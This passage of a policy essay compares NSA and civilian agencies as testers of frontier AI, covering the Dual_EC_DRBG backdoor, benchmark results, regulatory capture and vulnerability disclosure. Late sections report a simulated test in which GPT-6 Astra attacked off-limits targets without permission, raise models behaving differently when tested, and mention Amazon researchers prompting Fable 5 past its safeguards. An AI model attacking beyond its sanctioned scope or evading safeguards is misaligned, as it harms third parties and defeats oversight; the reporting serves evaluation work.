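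There is better evidence that someone else exploited the algorithm. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used it in devices that protect companies' private connections over the internet. Kostyuk and Landau cite a Bloomberg report that Juniper did so at the Defense Department's request, and that hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the algorithm's parameters in 2012. Anyone who substitutes their own Q can know the matching d, so the hackers did not need to steal NSA's secret. Including the algorithm in a product made it easy for an intruder to add a second backdoor, though NSA may have believed that only it could use the original.

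### The review of 2014 and the new rules

NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to investigate. The committee recruited seven experts, including Felten, the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Bart Preneel, and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. NIST gave them documents they had not asked for, and Cerf thought its staff were probably too hard on themselves.

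Felten concluded that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment" and had deferred extensively to NSA. He blamed a staff shortage and NIST's habit of adopting too much of ANSI's text. Committees like ANSI's often accept a member's proposal if it seems harmless, whereas NIST was supposed to judge each algorithm for itself. He found that NIST had honestly believed there was no backdoor. But a NIST employee told the panel that the agency should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have a backdoor, rather than whether it thought there was one.

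This distinction is useful because NIST could have answered the second question without knowing NSA's intentions. It could also have done so easily. Felten suggested that NIST could have chosen new points at a public ceremony, so that nobody would have had to trust either agency.

VCAT recommended that NIST hire more experts, hold open competitions where appropriate, and be able to assess NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It did not recommend cutting off contact, because NSA had sometimes improved NIST's standards, as with DES. How a small agency would fund this independence was less clear. The committee's chair called NIST's task "mission impossible", according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

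NIST finalised its new procedures in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment. It now accepts only written submissions on proposed standards. If NSA or another agency helps develop a standard, NIST names that agency, although the law may prevent it from naming the individuals. Rivest had wanted NIST to go further and put all its communication with NSA about standards in writing and on the public record. Federal law still required NIST to consult NSA.

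NIST became less dependent on NSA's expertise. The number of cryptographers in its computer security division more than tripled by 2019, and five or six visiting researchers join them each year, some funded by foreign governments. The division's budget rose from about $9 million in 2004 to $32 million in 2021, although some of that growth came before the scandal.

### Did other countries leave?

Kostyuk and Landau studied why NIST kept its position after such a failure. They interviewed cryptographers, engineers and officials in several countries, and looked at who still took part in NIST's work. Their best figure comes from NIST's project on post-quantum cryptography, meant to withstand future quantum computers that could break RSA and elliptic-curve systems. Researchers from 25 countries on six continents submitted 82 designs, compared with 15 complete entries for AES.

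This shows that experts were willing to work with NIST, but not necessarily that they trusted it. One cryptographer gave a more practical reason than trust, which is that people all over the world use the algorithms NIST picks. The study also didn't survey the businesses and foreign governments that use the standards. Landau had served on a board that advises NIST, and some of the interviewees worked there, so the sample may have been sympathetic to NIST.

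Still, no allied country set up a serious rival. The European Union had plenty of good cryptographers, but its members control their own national security, and Germany, France and Britain opposed giving the job to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Japan recommends its own list of ciphers, which few people outside Japan use. China started a post-quantum competition, and Russia has promoted its own ciphers, but other countries have little reason to trust either government more than the American one.

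Kostyuk and Landau give two explanations for NIST's recovery. The first is that NIST admitted its mistakes, changed its rules and had years of goodwill from AES. The second is that users had no good alternative. These explanations are hard to separate. If a good alternative had existed in 2013, NIST might have lost many more users however well it behaved.

The backdoor also led people to distrust standards that were probably sound. In the 1990s NSA had generated 15 other elliptic curves that NIST recommended, and for 16 years nobody complained about them. After the leaks, some cryptographers suspected that these had backdoors too. Kostyuk and Landau think that is extremely unlikely, and nobody has found a weakness in the curves. But standards groups began to consider replacements, and Google adopted a curve of Bernstein's without first consulting NIST. Distrust was only part of the reason,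 since Bernstein's curve was also fast and ready to use.

### Simon, Speck and Kyber

NSA lost more trust than NIST did. In 2013 it published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and later asked ISO to standardise them. Outsiders could examine both ciphers in full, and nobody had publicly broken either. But in 2018 the ISO committee rejected them, which Kostyuk and Landau attribute to NSA's refusal to fully explain the security reasoning behind the designs. By then, publishing a cipher without its rationale was no longer enough, at least when the cipher came from NSA. In 2005 ISO had accepted Dual_EC_DRBG from the Americans with far less argument, and DES had become a standard despite IBM's secrecy about the S-boxes.

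NIST has also faced suspicion. In 2022 Bernstein sued it for records of its dealings with NSA over post-quantum standards. In 2023 he argued that NIST had overstated the strength of Kyber-512, the smallest version of the method it had picked for exchanging keys. He said NIST had multiplied two figures for the work an attack takes when it should have added them, and he accused it of hiding how much NSA was involved. NIST replied that it disagreed with his analysis and that experts could reasonably differ on a question with no certain answer. It made Kyber a standard in 2024, including Kyber-512.

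This dispute is healthier than the one over Dual_EC_DRBG. Academic and company researchers, mostly in Europe, designed Kyber, and the argument is about a published calculation that other cryptographers can check. Anyone who sides with Bernstein can use a larger version of Kyber. NIST cannot prove that NSA had no private influence on its choice, but users can judge whether Kyber is safe without settling that question.

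### What would this look like in AI testing?

NIST, a civilian agency with legal authority over its own standards, still issued an NSA design that its staff could not evaluate. CAISI could end up in the same position if it relied on NSA's tests of hacking ability without fully understanding them. A civilian name on the report would then hide NSA's influence, whereas the June 2026 order at least makes it public that NSA's director decides.

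The lesson NIST drew from its mistake also applies to a classified AI benchmark. An independent check is worth having if the arrangement would let NSA, without anyone noticing, set a threshold to suit its spying or keep quiet about a software flaw that a model found during a test. This holds even if officials are right to believe that NSA would never do either.

Outside checking only partly limited the harm from Dual_EC_DRBG. Two researchers with no access to NSA's secrets could find the weakness because NIST had published the equations, and people who heard their 2007 warning could avoid the algorithm. But the Certicom application had described the same weakness a year earlier, and almost nobody read it. NIST waited six years after the warning to act, and products went on using the algorithm by default. Publishing a test therefore helps only if competent people examine it and the agency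 has to respond to what they find.

If the benchmark were classified and the models closed, outside researchers would have less to examine in AI than in encryption. They would also have less time, because a verdict on an AI model may matter for only a few months, while a bad encryption standard can stay in products for years, long enough to give researchers a chance to find the problem while it still matters. A skewed AI test could do its damage before anyone outside found the fault.

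## What can a security agency test that a civilian one cannot?

Only NSA can test a model against software flaws and networks that are themselves secret. The main argument for giving AI testing to NSA is that it would do the job better, because some tests need classified knowledge of weapons or software flaws, the government's best hackers work there, and security agencies already have secure facilities for handling secrets and can warn defenders quickly. These reasons are all at least partly true, but America's nuclear secrets belong to a civilian department, and civilian institutes have run demanding hacking tests with outside help.

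### Who makes the argument

Representative Himes said in May that NSA is "where our real computational brains are", according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. He also wanted people "across the government", including at Commerce, to look at what the models could do. In a June letter, Senator Budd called NSA's expertise "world-class" but still asked the White House to let CAISI continue testing. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of think-tank proposals, recommends that NSA's AI centre extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers, to help them detect threats.

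None of them asked for NSA to do all the testing. Anyone who wants that would also have to show that a civilian agency could not hire or borrow people with the same knowledge.

### Nuclear secrets

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a subject that requires classified knowledge to test. Much of the information that would make an answer about bomb design dangerous is still restricted data, a legal category Congress created in 1946, so a company's ordinary staff are not allowed to know whether their model's answer is correct.

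Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

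The classifier was hard to test because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' conversations. So Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate artificial questions, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA then checked the classifier's labels. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning questions, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the questions correctly.

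The result for harmless questions is weaker evidence than it looks. The three percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the questions were concerning, so if there were 300 questions, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless questions would have about a one-in-five chance of classifying all 80 correctly. In real use nearly all conversations are harmless, so a 2 per cent error rate could produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

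Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on real conversations. Some came from people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system recognised this when it reviewed several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught dangerous questions from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

This work needed people with access to nuclear secrets but not a military or intelligence agency, and NSA's hackers would have been little help. NNSA belongs to a civilian department that inherited the AEC's weapons work.

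### Secret software flaws

The NSA has a better claim to be irreplaceable in testing software skills. Most testers have no list of undisclosed flaws to check a model's answers against, but an agency that has kept some secret does. It could give the model the affected program and see whether the model finds them, confident that it had not read about them in training. The agency would also learn whether anyone with a subscription could now find the flaws its own spies rely on.

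A civilian tester could run this test only if NSA told it about the flaws. NSA would probably be reluctant to do that even if the tester's staff had security clearances, because a clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets but doesn't entitle them to see any particular one.

Civilian testers have partly worked around the problem. CAISI keeps some of its tests private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers, which does not require classifying the tests. In 2026, UK AISI instead built a network with no deliberate weakness and tested whether a model could get in.

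### What the civilian testers have found

CAISI's published work on hacking is mostly about Chinese models, but CAISI also tests American ones for comparison. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, the test built on 41 repaired flaws in the Chrome browser, and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult puzzles that require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. The ExploitBench score is the share of possible steps towards a working attack that the model completed.

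| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |

Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing attacks. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. A model's rank can therefore depend on which test an agency chooses.

CAISI also tested which requests GLM-5.2 would refuse. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without an obviously criminal purpose. Testing only the malicious requests would have made its safeguards look much stronger than they were.

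CAISI can also work quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let people download its files by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of its target on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20. In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, so the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

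AISI's older tests were becoming too easy. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of its expert-level puzzles but could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A later version completed it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder.

AISI spent five months building a harder network, which it called Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive research and has no planted way in. A security firm, SpecterOps, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's newest models got in every time they completed a run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

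| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. So a civilian tester got access before release and finished this test in four days, well within the 30 days that the American order allows.

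In Zero Energy, AISI turned off the models' hacking safeguards on purpose, but it also gave them more access to the company's internal systems than it meant to. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection. The access mistake, which AISI found and disclosed, suggests that even a well-funded civilian tester can struggle to set up a complicated network correctly.

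Outsiders cannot tell whether NSA would have done better, because its benchmark is classified. NSA has tried Mythos against American military networks, an opportunity AISI lacked. But a civilian tester could hire people to defend a simulated network, and AISI announced in April that it planned to build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

CAISI compares less favorably with AISI, the other civilian tester. When developers release a model, they publish a system card describing its abilities and the tests that they and others ran. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited AISI with discovering several weaknesses and CAISI with none. CAISI may still have found some, because companies decide what goes in their system cards and CAISI may report some findings privately. But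 this pattern is consistent with the large difference in the two testers' resources.

### Secure facilities and quick warnings

A tester that holds a copy of an unreleased model needs strong security, but testers can often work without a copy. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. It used cloud services, so the model files could stay with the companies.

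A classified test would not work on the company's own computers, because the questions would reveal secrets to the company. The tester would need the model on a classified computer, and the Energy Department can help with that. Its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, have classified facilities and experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to Horizon. The department's laboratories were also the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

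The argument about warnings is weaker. NSA can quickly alert the military and its suppliers, which it already works with, but hospitals, power companies and most of the civilian government get their warnings from CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. With Mythos Preview, early access for NSA did not guarantee access for CISA. NSA had begun testing the model by mid-May, according to Defense One's sources, but CISA still had no access weeks after its release, as IFP, a science policy think tank, pointed out.

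Britain did better in December. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, and by the next day the NCSC was publicly telling organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addressed all organisations, not just those that handle government secrets. The civilian tester and the security agency that issued the warning could both speak openly because the results were not classified.

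CISA would have trouble passing on warnings from any tester. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that under the Trump administration the agency had lost a third of its workforce and almost all its top permanent officials.

### Money and staff

CAISI has a smaller budget than its British counterpart, UK AISI, but press accounts differ on the size of the gap. An Associated Press article on ABC News reported that UK AISI had about eight times as much, while Transformer reported almost six times.

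The AP's and Transformer's figures are based on different budgets for CAISI. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, and a government fund for modernising technology lent it another $10 million over two years, for a total of about $15 million a year. UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is 8.6 times the appropriation, close to the AP's figure, and 5.7 times the total, close to Transformer's. The loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 budget years, the second of which ended in September, so by November, when the AP wrote about CAISI, its comparison was probably the more accurate one.

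IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, CAISI's whole $10 million appropriation would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer.

Several people have proposed giving CAISI more money. FedScoop reports that the House bill to write the centre into law provides $20 million a year, but that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

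| Annual budget | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation in each of the last three budget years |
| $20 million | The House bill |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the work the administration has assigned to CAISI |
| About $100 million | Obernolte's estimate |

It is hard to compare any of this with NSA. Its AI Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, and the centre's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, gives neither a budget nor a staff number. The centre claims "decades-long" expertise, but it describes its job as helping to protect the AI used by the government's national security systems and its defence suppliers. That work is related to measuring what a model could do for an attacker, but it is not the same.

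NSA's general reputation is also weak evidence that it has people to spare for testing, because its hackers already have other work. The Brennan Center adds that a political purge of NSA's leadership in 2025 could make the tests harder to coordinate.

### Can a civilian agency borrow what it lacks?

NSA's defenders could accept all this and still argue that more money would not give CAISI what NSA knows. NSA's staff watch foreign intelligence services, so they can tell whether a model's method of attack is new or one that China's hackers have used for years, and therefore how much the model would help a capable enemy. A civilian who has read only public reports would often have to guess.

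Cleared staff and borrowed experts can close much of this gap. CAISI can already draw on evaluators and advisers from other agencies, including for classified tests. Horizon cites reports that NSA's centre works with CAISI on evaluations. Trump's June memorandum also called for a reserve of vetted outside experts. IFP expects CAISI to rely on partners such as the Energy Department for chemical, biological and nuclear tests instead of hiring its own weapons scientists.

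A civilian agency that borrows staff depends on the lending agency, which decides whom to send and can recall them when it is busy. IFP considers temporary staff from other agencies too piecemeal to support even a small CAISI. The borrower must also be able to tell good advice from bad, which NIST could not do when it accepted Dual_EC_DRBG. CAISI is in a better position in one respect, because people in Washington think highly of its technical staff, who include Paul Christiano, the former leader of OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But there are too few of them to check everything.

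However large CAISI's budget, NSA is unlikely to share its list of unrepaired flaws or details of its access to foreign networks. Tests that depend on this knowledge would have to take place inside NSA, and a civilian body would see at most a summary of the results. These tests matter most for judging what a model could do for or against another government, and less for deciding whether it would help an ordinary criminal break into a hospital, because a tester can find that out on a simulated network.

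### Risks outside a security agency's field

Tests of hacking ability usually measure what a model can do when told to attack. A different danger is that a model attacks without permission. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a September test of this danger. AISI asked the model only to complete a hacking evaluation, then watched whether it went after off-limits targets. Some of its attempts were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software or services the target relies on. Another AI system simulated the environment, so no real systems were at risk, and AISI turned off the filters that would normally block such behaviour. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

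NSA's specialists would understand the attacks at least as well as AISI's. But they have less experience with the questions that follow, such as why the model ignored the limits, whether a change in its training would stop it, and whether it behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Answering those questions requires people who study how models learn.

Intelligence agencies have long dealt with employees who hide their intentions, and some of their methods for catching them might work on a deceptive model. NSA's centre also defines its field broadly, as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". But investigators can check a spy's history and usually recognise a motive, and testers cannot assume they can do either with a model.

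Biology is further from the NSA's work than hacking is. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects AI to cause a shock in biology soon, much as Mythos did in hacking, though others are sceptical. Horizon thinks different agencies would then take the lead, which would leave the government's main testing authority in the wrong agency.

A chatbot might harm ordinary users without revealing any secret or breaking into anything, for example by encouraging a troubled teenager to hurt himself or giving a patient dangerous medical advice. NSA has no particular skill in testing for such harm, and CAISI's mandate also concentrates on national security risks. Moving the tests from CAISI to NSA would therefore still leave no one in charge of testing for harm to ordinary users.

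## Who could capture an AI tester?

AI developers have more ways to influence a small civilian tester than to influence NSA, but NSA is more likely to let its own spying mission bias its judgement. The president can pressure either. The public evidence so far shows political pressure on CAISI's leaders, but not that anyone has changed a test result.

### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. The government can force people to do things, which no company can. An industry could use this power to get cash, but newcomers would then join and take a share. It may therefore prefer rules that keep rivals out or hold back competing products.

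Stigler's main example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railways most on short journeys. If railways influenced the rules, the limits should have been lower in states where the average rail journey was short, and they were. The limits were higher where farmers, another powerful group, owned many trucks. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

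Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but people now closely associate it with him. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that later scholars have accepted this kind of evidence too easily. An industry can benefit from a rule by accident, or because the rule is good for everyone. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

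1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove it wrong.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's.
3. That the industry deliberately pushed for this, hard enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. A partly captured agency is worth repairing rather than abolishing if the public is still better off with it than without it. An industry may also want weaker regulation rather than more of it, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". This is the more likely danger in AI testing. Because the tests are voluntary, developers cannot easily use them to keep rivals out. They would gain more from tests that were lenient or easy to ignore.

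A weak tester can still be useful to the companies it tests. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, even though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often cited this letter as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

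Their definition is mainly about industry, but political superiors and second missions can also distort an agency's judgement. The same standard of proof is useful in those cases. An accuser should be able to say what the tester ought to have done, what it did instead, and who caused the difference.

### Industry and the civilian tester

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense department, partly because Commerce's mission could conflict with safety. But in June 2026 Commerce placed unprecedented restrictions on an American developer's models, so the department does not always protect the industry.

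CAISI's dependence on voluntary access is a bigger problem, and no law requires developers to follow its advice. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside them, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. An agency with $10 million a year would find this help hard to refuse and, after a while, hard to do without. Its staff might then hesitate to publish a harsh report on the company that provided it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press article on ABC News. Money from Congress would make the centre less dependent on developers, so this request does not seem to be an attempt at capture.

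People also move between the developers and the centre. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI, and Collin Burns, whom the government chose as the centre's director in April 2026, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Carpenter and Moss's book discusses "cultural capture", in which regulators come to think like the people they regulate, sometimes without noticing. A tester who spent years at a laboratory might share its assumptions about which risks are serious, or hope to go back. But banning former employees would leave the centre with much less expertise, because few people outside the laboratories know how to test a frontier model. Someone who has trained one may also be better at spotting how a developer could make its results look better than they are.

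The best-documented case of developers influencing the testing rules is their feedback on the draft framework that the White House finished in August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent in joint comments. They asked to continue A/B testing while developing a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different people and compares the results.

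This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because three companies deliberately asked for a rule and got it. Whether the public lost anything is less clear. If the A/B tests let many people use a dangerous model before the government had seen it, the concession would defeat much of the purpose of early testing. If they only compare small variations of a model, government review of each one would cause long delays for little benefit. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because the White House has published neither the draft nor the final text. This secrecy makes capture hard to prove, or for an honest official to disprove.

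The framework's exclusion of open-weight models is also hard to explain as capture by the big developers of closed models, who would presumably like the government to put their open-weight competitors through the same tests. But Campus Technology suggests that the scheme could still favour the largest companies, because they already have the security teams and government contacts needed to take part.

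### Does defence contracting create the same dependence?

NSA is large enough to pay for its own computers and staff, but it needs the developers' models, as its brief loss of Mythos 5 in June showed. In a memorandum that month, Trump encouraged the national security agencies to buy from a range of suppliers so they would not depend on one company, according to Defense One. That is sensible, but only a few companies make the most capable models.

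As a paying customer, the government has more influence over a supplier than CAISI has over a developer that volunteers for testing. It can threaten to switch suppliers, and a developer that wants defence contracts will hesitate to refuse a test. But an agency that has built its operations around a model has a reason not to search hard for faults in it. Its officials may also want to work for the supplier later. Paul Nakasone, who was NSA's director until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. His appointment shows that officials move to industry from security agencies as well as civilian ones, though it does not show that NSA favours OpenAI.

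Contracting could also bias a tester against a company. NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, took on the job of judging Anthropic's models while the Pentagon was still in a legal dispute with the company over limits on their military use. A developer in that position might reasonably wonder whether a bad result reflected its model or the dispute.

### Three heads in four months

Burns was the first of CAISI's three heads between April and July 2026. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk summarises a Washington Post account in which officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department instead told Mitchell (2026), as reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that Burns was still going through the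 hiring process when it decided to choose someone else.

There was a legitimate concern, since a director should not judge his former employer's models. The usual remedy is for him to stay out of those decisions, which would have let the government keep a respected expert. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he was not obviously an unqualified political appointee. But he resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was to become acting head, according to a Commerce spokesperson cited in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

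The White House was also getting more involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report in The Information, a news website, on 12 October. The administration reportedly planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official. The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November may be part of the same arrangement.

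A White House official told The Information that the move was due to poor coordination with Commerce. This is plausible, because the centre's findings had been reaching decision-makers but had little effect on their decisions. Britain's experience also gives some support to the hope that closeness to power will help the centre. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. Few people would say that this closeness has made AISI's tests less honest.

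An elected president is also entitled to direct the executive branch, and how much risk the country should accept is a political decision. But political superiors could influence the test findings as well as that decision. UK AISI has a large budget and regularly publishes results on the leading American models, so outsiders would have some chance of noticing if its findings changed to suit a minister. The American centre is small and has already had to stop publishing once, so it has less protection from political pressure.

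Moving the tests to NSA would not solve this. The president can replace NSA's director too, and the agency's leadership was purged in 2025. NSA might be harder to pressure than CAISI because it is larger and has many other duties. But journalists learned of Burns's removal within days, and they would have much more trouble learning that someone had raised a classified threshold to spare a favoured company.

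### The June restrictions

The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show how little a tester's work can matter. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon raised its concerns with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

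Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The ban on foreign users also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it had no quick way to check users' nationality.

The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn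 the order.

CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic shut it off, and Fall held technical meetings about it. But Transformer concludes that CAISI had only a marginal role in the decision, which came out of a struggle between Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. CAISI's role was similarly marginal when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

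Anthropic's tests suggested that the alarm was excessive. Every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extremely strong. If CAISI had reached this view by 12 June, the officials in charge disregarded it; otherwise, they acted without waiting for their own experts.

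They may have had good reason to hurry, because a real weakness in Fable 5 could have helped criminals within hours. The pressure also led Anthropic to train a new safety filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but blocked more harmless requests from programmers too. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the remaining controls four days later.

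Stigler might have asked whether Amazon gained from the shutdown. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it also stood to lose business, and there is no public evidence that it asked for the shutdown. The case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for industry capture. It is better evidence that political officials can make a testing agency irrelevant without changing anything it writes.

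### NSA as tester and user

An agency's judgement can also go wrong without outside pressure. Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, fits this pattern because new reactors were far easier to count than accidents prevented by stricter rules.

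NSA officials can similarly point to a foreign network they have broken into or a message they have read, but not to an attack that never happened because someone repaired a flaw. Biber doubts that agencies can usually correct this themselves, partly because they recruit and promote people who believe in the main mission.

NSA's wish to use the models could affect its testing in two opposite ways. Designating a model opens the way to early access, so the agency has a reason to set the threshold low and designate many models. A low threshold would also suit a cautious public, as long as designations did not become so common that people ignored them. But NSA might play down a model's danger if it feared that politicians would restrict it, as they did in June, and cut off the agency's own staff.

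CAISI's second duty, helping American technology companies avoid burdensome rules abroad, could lead it to judge American models more leniently than Chinese ones. That could bias comparisons between them, but it gives the centre no reason to leave a vulnerability in anyone's software.

### A model finds a flaw

Suppose that during a test a model finds an unknown flaw in a program that both American hospitals and foreign ministries use. The tester can tell the vendor privately, publish the flaw at once, or keep it secret. A civilian tester and NSA would gain different things from each choice:

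| Choice | Civilian tester | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the vendor | The hospitals get a repair, and the tester can show that its work is useful | American systems get a repair, but NSA loses a way into the ministries |
| Publish at once | Some attention, at the cost of warning attackers before there is a repair | Very little, and it loses the flaw |
| Stay silent | A question for future tests that no model has seen | A way to spy until somebody else finds the flaw |

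When a civilian tester finds a flaw, its best choice is nearly always to tell the vendor and publish after the repair, since it can write new test questions. The NSA faces a dilemma, because keeping a flaw secret to read a hostile government's messages might save lives, but so might disclosing it to protect hospitals.

Keeping a software flaw secret can do serious harm. For years the NSA kept an attack on Microsoft Windows known as EternalBlue. Hackers published it in April 2017, and the next month criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

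The United States makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency submits a newly discovered flaw with a recommendation, and other agencies with an interest in it have five business days to agree or object. A board from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, Defense and the CIA, settles disagreements, by vote if necessary. Its members consider how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. The charter favours telling the vendor in most cases, and the board must reconsider any flaw it keeps secret every year.

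In the example, Commerce could argue for the hospitals and the CIA for the spies. NSA would have a vote through the Defense Department and would run the board's secretariat, so it would learn of any flaw civilian testers submitted. A civilian tester that used this process would therefore give NSA a chance to ask for the flaw.

The case for telling the vendor about a flaw is stronger when an AI model found it. If the developer is about to release the model, thousands of customers may soon be able to find the same flaw by asking the model to look for it. The NSA might be able to keep such a flaw secret for only a few weeks, whereas one that took its best people months to discover could stay useful for years.

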